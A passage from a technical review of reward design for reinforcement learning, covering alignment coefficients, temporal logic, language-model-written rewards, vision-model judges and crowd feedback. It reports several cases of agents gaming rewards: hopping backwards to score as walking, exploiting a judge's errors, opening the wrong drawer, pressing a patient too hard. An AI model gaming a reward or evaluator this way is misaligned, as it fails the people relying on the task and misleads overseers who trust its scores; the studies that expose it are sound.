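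In the paper's example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten therefore averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, whereas a sensible person would rank it below. These four options make six pairs, and the two rankings match on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient is fairly high, even though the one disagreement is about whether to send out a car that crashes on every tenth trip, because it counts all disagreements equally.

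Eleven practitioners tested the coefficient on Hungry-Thirsty. In each round they chose between two ready-made rewards, guided by a ranking of 12 trajectories. They picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a chart of the rankings raised this to 95%. Participants also reported a lower workload. However, the researchers generated the ranking from the task's own score, so it contained none of the mistakes a human expert might make. The time savings they measured were not significant and did not account for the effort of ranking.

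*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, January 2026) reports a later, harder test. Another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must touch down between two flags. One of the authors acted as the expert and judged pairs of clips, 15 of which the participants could watch. All 11 could see the return that their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when participants had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time when they had not.

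The averages hide a wide spread.

| Group | Landing success for each participant's reward |
|---|---|
| Without the coefficient | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 99% |
| With the coefficient | 0%, 17%, 60%, 99%, 100%, 100% |

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test), but one more success among the five people without the coefficient would have doubled that group's average. The coefficient was also an unreliable guide to individual rewards. One reward with a coefficient of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while another with 0.62 produced one every time. Another participant rewarded safe landings and nothing else, which gave a coefficient of 0.73 but only 17% success, probably because early in training the agent rarely landed and so had little to learn from. Agreement with an expert shows that a reward specifies roughly the right task, but not that an agent can learn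 from it.

The work was still laborious with the coefficient, as participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained reward models that maximise the coefficient directly, which requires the designer to answer comparisons again. Answering comparisons is probably a better use of an untrained user's time, since four of the five participants who worked without the coefficient failed completely, even though all 11 participants in the study had advanced degrees.

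### Specifications in temporal logic

Formal languages avoid the problem of choosing numbers. In linear temporal logic, the patrol between a table and a fridge from the earlier teaching experiments is

always (eventually (at the table, and eventually (at the fridge)))

In words, the agent must at every moment still have a visit to the table ahead of it, followed at some point by a visit to the fridge. An agent that stands still breaks this rule, and so does one that makes the trip once and stops. Without "always", a single trip would be enough. Small changes can completely alter the meaning. "Always eventually at the table" means the agent must keep coming back, while "eventually always at the table" means it must at some point go there and stay.

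Even trained people find this hard. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. Over two years they tested students on a logic course (90, 57 and 11 people in successive years) and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. They asked people to translate formulas into English and English into formulas, and to judge whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula.

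People made errors in all three tasks, and researchers made errors similar to the students'. Translating English into formulas caused the most trouble. Telling an agent what to do requires this kind of translation, and the software will carry out a mistaken formula just as it would a correct one. Greenman and colleagues had the last group of students explain their reasoning aloud, which confirmed that many errors came from misconceptions about the logic rather than slips.

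Two examples show how the logic differs from ordinary speech. In one survey question, a panel's red light comes on only at the second step. The panel doesn't satisfy the formula "Red", because a formula with no word for time applies only to the first step. "Until" is also stricter than in English. "Avoid the table until you reach the charger" requires the agent to reach the charger, whereas someone who says "keep off the floor until it dries" isn't promising that it will dry.

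Reading a formula well enough to approve it is a separate skill from writing one. In *STL* (2023), people judged whether a formula guaranteed that a team would win a game of capture the flag. A formula could fail because no plan satisfied it or because some plan that satisfied it would lose. The first failure resembles the impossible goals in the suitcase study, and the second is underspecification. Finding one winning plan that satisfies the formula is not enough to approve it, because the agent may choose another that loses.

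### Teaching a formula through lessons

Untrained users may never need to see the formula. In *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback* (Wang, Trimbach and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers taught a simulated robot with "good" and "bad" without seeing it, and their lessons built on one another. In the most common sequence for the patrol, people first taught a single trip from the table to the fridge, step by step, and then added "always" to turn it into a patrol.

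After each lesson, the agent adds what it has learned to its stock of formulas. It then generates candidates for the next lesson by applying fixed templates, such as "always X" or "X and Y", to that stock, so it never has to search all possible formulas at once. Each lesson must involve time, because a bare fact such as "at the table" is already true or false before the agent acts, which leaves the trainer nothing to judge. Wang and colleagues proved that the number of interactions grows manageably with the length of the formula if the trainer can break the mission down suitably and makes few enough mistakes.

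Learning a lesson poorly didn't always stop the agent from learning the final mission. In 25 of 59 attempts, it learned the mission more accurately than at least one of the lessons leading up to it. One reason is that the last lesson teaches the mission itself, so the agent can still identify the right formula from that lesson's feedback.

However, the measure of success, 90% approval from a perfect trainer, was lenient. On the map in the study, "avoid the table until you reach the charger" and "reach the charger" scored 98% for similarity, because they call for the same move almost everywhere. An agent that had learned nothing about the table could therefore probably have passed. A user with a vase on the table would give the instruction because of the few moves on which the two formulas differ.

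## Experiments in which language models write the reward

People who write reward functions usually know what matters in the task but get the numbers wrong. A large language model can write code and has learned much common sense from its training text, so a user might only need to describe the task in words and let the model choose the numbers.

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions for 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot. On 83% of the tasks, agents did better with these rewards than with rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks. The learning algorithm kept the settings that suited the human rewards, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the human rewards.

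Eureka also taught a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen, which Ma and colleagues describe as infeasible with hand-written rewards. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then was trained on the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. A hand trained on the full sequence from the start never completed a cycle.

Eureka improved on the human reward function it started from, even when that function was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at building a reward from them. If that is right, a language model supplies much of what a non-expert lacks.

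### Propose, train, score, revise

Eureka and its successors follow roughly the same loop:

1. A program gives the language model a description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward.
2. The model writes several candidate reward functions, most of them weighted sums of a few parts.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy under each candidate.
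4. A fitness function scores each policy, for instance by how often it succeeds.
5. The program keeps the best reward and shows it to the model, along with a record of how each part changed during training. The model then writes the next batch.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces the BIRD benchmark, describes a run of Eureka in which a robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model a report of how the values of its parts, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then revised the reward.

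The record of the reward's parts helps because a success rate alone doesn't show which line of code to change. Without that record, Eureka's average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

Writing several candidate rewards at once is necessary because most of them may be bad. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average candidate fails. If each candidate had a 20% chance of working, a batch of eight would contain at least one good reward 83% of the time, and a batch of 16 would 97% of the time.

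These methods need so much training that they depend on a fast simulator. Eureka trains up to 16 policies in each of five rounds and repeats the search five times, for up to 400 training runs per task. BIRD normally uses 40 runs of a million steps each, or 20 million each for tasks in which a robot assists a patient. At 15 steps a second, a physical robot would need about a month to complete all 40 of the shorter runs and about 20 months for the longer ones.

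### Who scores the candidates

The loop also needs a way to tell which policy is best. This is easy when the task is pressing a button, but Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) point out in *REvolve* that someone who could write a good fitness function for driving could probably write a good reward too. In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025), users describe the task and experts define success in code. The description and the code can conflict, so a second language model tries to reconcile them.

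REvolve uses people's judgements instead. In each of seven generations, ten volunteers compared 20 pairs of videos apiece and ticked boxes to mark what was good or needed improvement. REvolve converted their choices into Elo ratings, as in chess, and used these as fitness scores. GPT-4 then modified the better rewards or combined parts of two of them. REvolve also keeps a varied population of rewards, whereas Eureka discards all but the best.

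A new group of evaluators rated REvolve's final driving policy at 1575, compared with 1586 for a human driver and 1397 for a policy trained on an expert's reward. These ratings imply that people would prefer the human driver to REvolve's policy about 52% of the time, and REvolve's policy to the one trained on the expert's reward about 74%. In heavier traffic, a new policy trained with REvolve's reward lasted 135 of 1,000 steps on average, while the human driver completed them all. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the agent's vision system failed to detect oncoming cars.

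The 1,400 comparisons equal the larger number used in the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, so using a language model did not much reduce the human judgement needed here. The seven generations also took about two weeks on 16 graphics processors.

A person's comments can replace most of this search when the first reward is nearly right. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a reward from a one-sentence instruction and an expert's summary of the environment. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, the resulting policies matched or beat those trained on experts' rewards. For a four-legged robot, the instruction "lie down" did not specify which way up the robot should be, and one comment about its torso corrected the behaviour. On a block-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had used an expert's example from another task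 to write the first reward. Without such an example, the comments helped less.

### Six methods with equal budgets

Researchers had proposed many improvements to the loop, but tested them on different tasks with different models. *Bird's-Eye View* therefore ran six published methods on up to 21 tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search. The sixth, CARD, trained only four and did worse, though by less than the tenfold difference in the number of policies would suggest.

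REvolve did best overall, falling behind another method, RDA, only on the humanoid tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat its rivals. In these tests, however, REvolve ranked its candidates with the benchmark's own reward or success signal, so its lead is evidence for its search strategy but doesn't show whether human comparisons help.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in up to three methods. Only four clearly helped:

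- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation.

Many of the more elaborate ideas, including several of the researchers' own, had small or uncertain effects. Revising a reward also had limited benefit. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, a single batch of 16 candidate rewards did about as well as 16 spread over several rounds, though the extra rounds helped on three harder tasks.

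Next, the researchers built their own recipe by adding simple choices to RDA, such as having the model explain its idea before writing the code and keeping the current reward until another beats it. They tested 24 variations on four tasks. The final recipe has two versions. ERA-S ranks candidates with the benchmark's reward, while ERA-U uses no benchmark scores and relies on a model that judges video frames. ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, even when the tasks used to develop them were excluded. ERA-U's success is the best sign so far that the loop can work without an expert's fitness function, at least where a camera can show whether the task is done.

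### What the benchmark scores missed

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips of the trained agents without knowing which method had produced each. They judged whether the agent had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and the rank correlation between the completion ratings and the benchmark scores.

| Tasks | Benchmark score | Human rating of completion | Correlation |
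|---|---|---|---|
| Simple manipulation | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assisting a patient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On the assistive tasks, the raters' scores were too high. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the right place. The benchmark measured contact directly. On the humanoid tasks, the benchmark gave too much credit for upright forward movement that neither rater would call walking.

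Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's full reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the benchmark was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple programs, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned similar rewards. On a task of scratching a patient's itch, one policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

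The study is small, and the raters knew its purpose. Its correlation for the assistive tasks is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76. But a small study is enough to show that hopping backwards is a poor way to walk. A better search will find more such behaviour if that behaviour can score well. A user who asked the robot to scratch an itch would probably not think to mention a limit on force, and the language model did not reliably supply one from common sense.

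### When a fuller description does not help

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested how much adding detail to the request helps a language model write a reward, using simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic. The model was given either no description of the user's priorities, a realistic description, or a very detailed one written by a model that had seen the true reward's code. They scored each reward with the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures agreement between rankings from −1 to 1.

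For an insulin reward that put health risks first, the coefficient was 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. These differences are well within the margin of error. Descriptions helped much more when the goal was to maximise the average speed of traffic, where the detailed one raised the coefficient from 0.67 to 1.00. When the traffic reward also valued safe distances, the coefficient was only 0.17 even with the detailed description.

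Their alternative, EARS, asks for comparisons of hypothetical outcomes. Two language models, one playing the user and the other an interviewer, first exchange messages to choose a few measurable features and estimate the likely range of each. For a lockdown, these might be the number of critical cases and the strictness of the rules. The program then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, such as fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown or more under lighter rules. It selects for comparison the pairs for which the preferred outcome is most uncertain, and calculates each feature's weight from the answers.

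In the insulin example, a language model that read the realistic description and answered such questions produced a reward with a coefficient of 0.85. The description evidently contained enough information for the model to choose between outcomes, although the model could not turn it directly into suitable weights. EARS usually did better than writing the reward directly, though not for the traffic reward that valued safe distances. It found the reward without any practice, but an agent would still have to practise to learn from it.

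Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also had a program answer using the true reward. These results are weaker evidence because the program's scoring rule came from the same 500 trajectories they used to test the learned rewards. They also did not train agents on the learned rewards.

No people wrote descriptions or answered questions in this study. An ordinary user would have to give perhaps 1,000 answers about outcomes that might be physically impossible. Each answer would also take longer, because weighing deaths against months of lockdown is slower than picking the better of two backflips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason about such outcomes, and propose a study with experts in the relevant fields.

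### Requests about order and manner

A user might ask a rescue robot to deliver all the medicine before starting on the food, and to avoid danger while carrying anything. Like the patrol, the first request needs memory, here of what the robot delivered last. Language models asked to write a reward without that memory often invented a variable to stand for it.

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, had the model write two rewards instead. The upper reward scores the choice of the next subtask and can depend on the previous subtask. The lower reward scores individual actions and can depend on the current subtask. The table shows how many of the policies that completed the task also followed the request as well as possible, as measured by the researchers' own reward.

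| Simulated task | One reward | Two rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering supplies | 12.5% | 69% |
| Moving food to a sink | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad in a set order | 10% | 93% |

A single reward could have expressed the salad order, but only one candidate did, because the code had to infer from coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping. Naming the subtasks made the reward easier to write as well as more expressive. The comparison somewhat favours the two-level method because its prompts separated requests about order from requests about manner, while the single-reward prompts combined them. The researchers also supplied the list of subtasks.

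Thirty non-experts recruited online, 15 for each of two tasks, read the requests and rated videos of the agents without knowing which method had produced them. They gave the two-level agents 4.76 out of 5 for delivering one kind of supply at a time, compared with 2.42 for the others. For the salad, the ratings were 4.47 and 1.70. This is good evidence that non-experts can see the improvement, but the raters did not write the requests themselves.

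### Models that judge the video

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can score an agent's behaviour directly, so nobody has to write reward code or a fitness function. An early difficulty is that an agent can score well without completing the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut got high scores by exploiting such a model's mistakes and never completed the assembly.

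In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings of real robots, asking each to rate progress from 1 to 5. None did well across all the tasks. They then trained two smaller models to give these ratings. Most existing recordings show successes, so they created failures by pairing a video with the wrong instruction or cutting it short. The two models came first and fourth in the test. Rewards from the larger one also taught a physical robot better than those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model from Google, but rewards given by people worked better still.

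General models can also be sensitive to wording, which matters if untrained users write the instructions. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, showed models the same video with about nine versions of one instruction. Changing "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" so that it began "After picking radish" could change a model's verdict from failure to success. The table shows how often a model gave both verdicts on one video.

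| Model | Synonyms | Action reworded as a goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 16% |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 3% | 9% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 3% | 11% |

The specialised models were the most consistent, and neither larger size nor explicit reasoning reliably made the general models more so. A single rewording changed the verdict less often than one might infer from these figures, about 10% of the time for GPT-5.1 in the last column.

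Even a specialised reward model can reinforce the wrong behaviour. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a robot policy to open a particular drawer, using the reward model Robometer. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own signal raised only the success rate. The same problem occurred with the larger RoboReward model and on a physical robot.

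Suppose the judge gives 5 for opening the right drawer, 3 for the wrong drawer and 1 for fumbling at the handle. This ranks the three outcomes correctly, but a policy that mostly fumbles can increase its score by opening either drawer, including the wrong one. Two common checks would miss this problem: whether the judge can tell success from failure, and whether success rises during training. Developers could find it before training by scoring the untrained policy's failures and looking for any that score well above the rest.

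Lee and colleagues found in simulation that more accurate judges generally train better policies (a correlation of 0.83). But a judge that is accurate on average can still overrate a failure, as with the doorway in the earlier example. Judges may also become less useful as the agent improves. In the BIRD study, Claude Opus 5 matched the human raters on poor policies, but on good ones its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for people.

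### Does this help non-experts?

A language model's pretrained knowledge clearly reduces the work of writing a reward for someone who already has a simulator and a reliable way to measure success. There is much less evidence that it lets untrained people specify complex behaviour. The table shows who did what in the main studies.

| Study | Who described the task | What guided the search or revision | What outsiders did |
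|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (Eureka) | the benchmark's designers, where possible | task score | 20 people compared two running styles |
| Xie and colleagues (Text2Reward) | researchers | the authors' comments, on two tasks | nothing |
| Hazra and colleagues (REvolve) | researchers | volunteers' comparisons | compared videos throughout |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | researchers | benchmark signal or a model's ratings | nothing |
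| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (EARS) | language models | answers from a program or a model | nothing |
| Qian and colleagues | researchers | checks that the task was completed | 30 people rated videos |

None of these studies used a task description written by an untrained person. The 20 people in the Eureka study mostly preferred a slower, steadier run that GPT-4 had produced from written comments. Comments can therefore improve on a benchmark score, but the 20 people did not write them. Xie and colleagues gave the feedback in Text2Reward themselves, looking only at videos and learning curves to imitate what a non-expert user would see. A survey, *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), incorrectly describes that feedback as coming from non-expert users.

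Untrained people are best placed to watch the results and say which is better, as REvolve's volunteers did. They would still need views that show what matters, such as the force on a patient's arm. BIRD reports that some of its task descriptions were inaccurate and that some camera angles hid the outcome from the model judging it. The camera problem was discovered only when people looked at the clips.

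## Trials on harder tasks: crowds, contests and physical robots

Untrained people can watch two clips and say which is better, but some of their answers will be wrong. Most of the methods so far turn those answers into the reward, so the agent may pursue a mistake. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) uses people's answers in a way that avoids this.

### Answers that only guide exploration

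Their method, Human Guided Exploration or HuGE, is for tasks that consist of reaching a given state, such as a kitchen with three particular doors open. A person sees two situations the agent has been in and says which is closer to the goal. From these comparisons, a program learns to estimate each situation's distance to the goal, f, in much the same way as it would fit a reward model. The agent then repeats three steps:

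1. It picks a situation it has already reached, with a probability proportional to exp(−αf), where α sets how much it trusts the estimates.
2. It returns to that situation and acts at random for a while, which takes it to new ones.
3. It treats each trajectory as a correct demonstration of how to reach the situations along it, and trains its policy to imitate it.

With α = 1, an agent that has reached three situations with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3 picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With α = 0, it ignores people's answers and picks each a third of the time.

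The third step, hindsight relabelling, doesn't use the answers. If an agent sets out for the microwave and ends up at the sink, its path is still an example of how to get to the sink. If people wrongly say that the sink is close to the goal, the agent wastes time exploring around it but doesn't learn to stay there. An agent that treated the same answers as a reward might settle at the sink, like the agent in the doorway.

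This protection depends on someone stating the goal correctly in advance, because the answers cannot correct a wrong goal. HuGE also couldn't teach a patrol, because a patrol has no final state. In simulation, random errors in the answers slowed the agent but did not stop it from succeeding. Torne and colleagues did not test what happens when the people answering share a misconception, which could keep steering the agent away from the only route to the goal.

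In the crowd experiment, 109 people in 13 countries helped a simulated robot arm learn to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. They were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers and their collaborators, and almost three-quarters had a degree. Each was asked for about 30 answers, which took less than two minutes on average, so the 2,678 answers took about three hours in total. The agent learned the task and did better than one taught with simulated answers and one taught by four people. Those four people gave only 1,670 answers, however, so the crowd may have helped more simply because it gave more answers.

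To teach a physical robot, Torne and colleagues used one annotator per task instead of the crowd, and they first gave the robot five imperfect demonstrations.

| Task for the physical robot | Answers | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object | about 130 | 20 to 30 hours |
| Drawing the letter U | 150 | 6 hours |

At the crowd's pace, either set of answers would take about ten minutes. The robot therefore needs far more time than the people answering, and asking questions more often can reduce the robot's time. In a simulated maze of four rooms, an agent that asked more often needed more answers in total but less practice. Torne and colleagues suggest asking often on a physical robot and rarely in a simulator.

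### How good are a crowd's labels?

HuGE needs a goal state, so many tasks still require learning a reward from people's answers. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected such answers by paying about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics to label behaviour in 30 tasks. The workers received a description of each task, criteria for judging the behaviour and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in questions they had already answered, and discarded labels from workers who did poorly on them.

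On one task, a left turn across traffic, the examples and the filter each raised the workers' accuracy, and together they brought agreement with the researchers to 98%. This shows that untrained people can reliably apply someone else's criteria. It is weaker evidence of what they would have preferred themselves, and a filter that removes people who disagree is bound to increase agreement.

The researchers then trained agents on existing recordings, using the benchmark's own reward, simulated answers or the crowd's answers. The table gives average results for one learning algorithm. In the first three rows, a score of 100 means expert performance.

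| Tasks | Benchmark's reward | Simulated answers | Crowd's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Using a robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving (success rate) | 70% | 63% | 71% |

The crowd's answers were about as useful as simulated ones, except perhaps for the robot hand. The driving result is notable because the hand-written reward combined eight factors and had been revised many times. But the crowd's advantage came entirely from the left turn, where success rose from 53% to 70%. In one run, the crowd-trained agent waited behind a slow car that the agent trained on the hand-written reward hit. The hand-written reward did better on the other two driving tasks.

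When agents learn from recordings, good results do not prove that the labels were good. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human labels for two sets of recordings of a robot hand turning a pen, and found that 60% of the labels for one set and 55% for the other contradicted the true reward. Random mistakes would produce an error rate of at most 50%, so these people may have been judging something other than what the reward measures. Yuan, Hao and colleagues used the same two sets of recordings, and their agents did about as well with the crowd's answers as with simulated ones. If the crowd's labels were similarly poor, much of the agents' skill must have come from the recordings.

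Another problem is that people use different criteria. The crowd labels that none of Zhou and Biyik's methods could fit well came from this collection. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, tested this directly by keeping the number of comparisons fixed while increasing the number of people who gave them from 10 to 100. Methods that fit a single reward model got worse, while their own method, which blends four reward models in proportions that depend on the clip, was hardly affected. With labels from 100 people, it scored 84.3 on the walking and running tasks, against 77.4 for the same network with a single model.

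### Deciding whom to trust

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that, unlike PrefMoE, records who gave each answer and learns how much to trust each teacher. It replaces β in the noisy-rational formula with a trust value α for each teacher, which can be negative, and learns a single reward shared by all the teachers. A teacher with α = 0 is guessing. One with α = −1 picks the worse option as often as one with α = 1 picks the better, and is just as informative because the program can reverse their answers.

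Two solutions always fit the answers equally well. Reversing the reward and the sign of every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, but an agent trained on the wrong version would do the opposite of what most teachers wanted. The method therefore starts with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero everywhere, so that the majority determines which direction the reward first moves. In tests with ten teachers, it found the right solution about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered adversarial ones, but learned the reversed reward when adversarial teachers were in the majority.

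The method also worked when the agent had to learn a policy. When one of the four teachers was adversarial, it succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into place, compared with 100% for an agent given the true reward. PEBBLE, which treats all teachers as equally reliable, almost never succeeded.

All these teachers were simulated, as were those in Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which applies a similar idea to "right" and "wrong" labels by estimating each trainer's reliability during training. Real people seldom give wrong answers consistently and on purpose, but someone with different aims can look as if they do. If three teachers want a car to drive fast and a fourth wants it to drive slowly, the method of Hosseini and colleagues would reverse the fourth person's answers and count them as further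 evidence that the car should drive fast. Reversing the answers is sensible if that person is sabotaging the training, but not if they are a passenger who is afraid of crashing.

### Minecraft tasks described only in words

In the crowd studies, researchers had a reward or a goal state against which to check the results. The MineRL BASALT competition did without either. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe four tasks in the building game Minecraft, each specified by a short description in English:

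- find a cave;
- make a scenic waterfall;
- build a pen and fill it with animals without disrupting the nearby village;
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging it.

A program can't easily check whether a waterfall is scenic, so people judged the results. For each comparison, a contractor read the task description, watched videos of two agents attempting the task in the same world, and chose the agent that had done better. The organisers collected thousands of these choices and turned them into ratings with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo.

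About 300 people registered, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. Teams could use any method, and the organisers supplied a set of human demonstrations. The table shows scores for the top three teams and a simple imitation program. A score of 0 is the average for the task.

| Team | How its agents worked | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | hand-written plan, image classifier and learned navigation | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
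| obsidian | imitation, with a memory of recent steps | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | imitation | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Organisers' program | simpler imitation | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

KAIROS trained its classifier on about 82,000 images that people had labelled by content, such as a cave, water or animals. Engineers then wrote rules for what the agent should do in each case, such as ending the cave task when the classifier was confident that the agent was inside a cave. The team obsidian used only the demonstrations. Its agent's memory helped it stay near its finished waterfall and end the task there.

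NotYourRL tried to learn a reward from comparisons but ran out of time to collect them from people. The team instead generated them with a program, assuming that human play was better than the agent's, that the agent's was better than random play, and that later clips were better than earlier ones. The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task, but a model can easily distinguish human play from an agent's without learning what makes a good waterfall. Training the agent on this reward produced no visible improvement, so the team left the reward model out.

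None of the top three teams' agents learned from a person judging their behaviour, even though the competition was meant to promote learning from human feedback and its rules allowed ten hours of live feedback. Engineers and expert players did most of the work of turning the English description into something an agent could pursue. The contest is therefore good evidence of what skilled teams could build from such a description, but it did not test whether an untrained person could teach an agent the same task.

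The contest was also a poor test of which method was best, since the teams differed in skill and effort as well as in approach. The top three scored an average of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. Based on the usual uncertainty in a single rating, the standard error of each average could be as high as 0.35, so their order may be due to chance.

All the agents fell well short of people. Even on the cave task, which the organisers intended to be the easiest, the best agents succeeded far less often than human players, and no team made much progress on the house task. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the organisers' second contest, held in 2022, which encouraged teams to start from foundation models (large models already trained on broad data) and again used human judges and TrueSkill. Both contests took place before the long-running agents of 2026, so their scores are a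 poor guide to what an agent could build in Minecraft now. The judging method remains more useful, because it works for any task that people can recognise as done well.

### An assistant that works out the goal as it helps

The BASALT agents started work with a fixed idea of their task and could not check it with anyone. In an assistance game, the agent starts uncertain about the user's goal and learns about it while they work together. The user and the agent are two players with the same reward function, but only the user knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016.

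Suppose a user has laid a row of bricks, and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the start of a wall and a 40% chance that it is a path. Adding a brick on top saves the user one action if it is a wall, but costs two if it is a path, because the user has to remove the brick and repair the surface. If p is the probability of a wall, adding the brick is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

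With p = 0.6, the value of helping is −0.2, so the agent should wait. If the user then puts a brick on top, p might rise to 0.95 and the value to 0.85, so the agent should start helping. No one needs to program the agent to be cautious, because waiting is the better move while the goal is unclear. The user also has a reason to start with the brick that best reveals the goal.

Earlier assistance games mostly had about ten or fewer possible reward settings, in small grid worlds. Laidlaw and colleagues created one in Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Identifying the user's goal through comparisons would take at least 1,329 answers if all goals were equally likely. An assistant that watches the user build learns from actions the user would have taken anyway. Laidlaw and colleagues extended AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, with a neural network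 that predicts the user's next actions and the reward. The assistant can then plan ahead under different possible goals.

In a study with human participants, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to complete building tasks. This is stronger evidence than a simulated user could provide, because real people did not behave exactly as the assistant predicted. But the result shows only that the assistant saved effort on building tasks with a definite end. A person designing their own house might accept a wall they hadn't planned because it was already there, and this would count as help if measured by the number of actions. The approach also needs a good model of how people act on their goals, which has to be assumed because observation alone cannot supply it.

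### Correcting a robot while it works

A physical robot can break things, so the people who train robots often want to be able to take over. One widely used method is HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The robot starts with some demonstrations and then practises while an operator watches. When it is about to go wrong, the operator takes control and shows it what to do. The robot stores the demonstrations and corrections and learns from them along with its own attempts.

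Robots trained with HIL-SERL reached near-perfect success rates on tasks such as precise assembly and coordinating two arms after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice. That is a small fraction of the practice in most of the simulated experiments, and short enough to make teaching a physical robot by trial and error practical. But the researchers ran the experiments themselves. They knew how the algorithm learned and were experienced with the controls, so the result does not show how long a newcomer would take.

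In *π\*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a larger model on demonstrations, the model's own attempts and corrections by expert operators. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The training method, RECAP, estimates the advantage of each action, the same quantity that COACH assumed praise represents. The model receives this estimate as an extra input, so it learns to distinguish better actions from worse ones and can later be prompted to produce the better ones.

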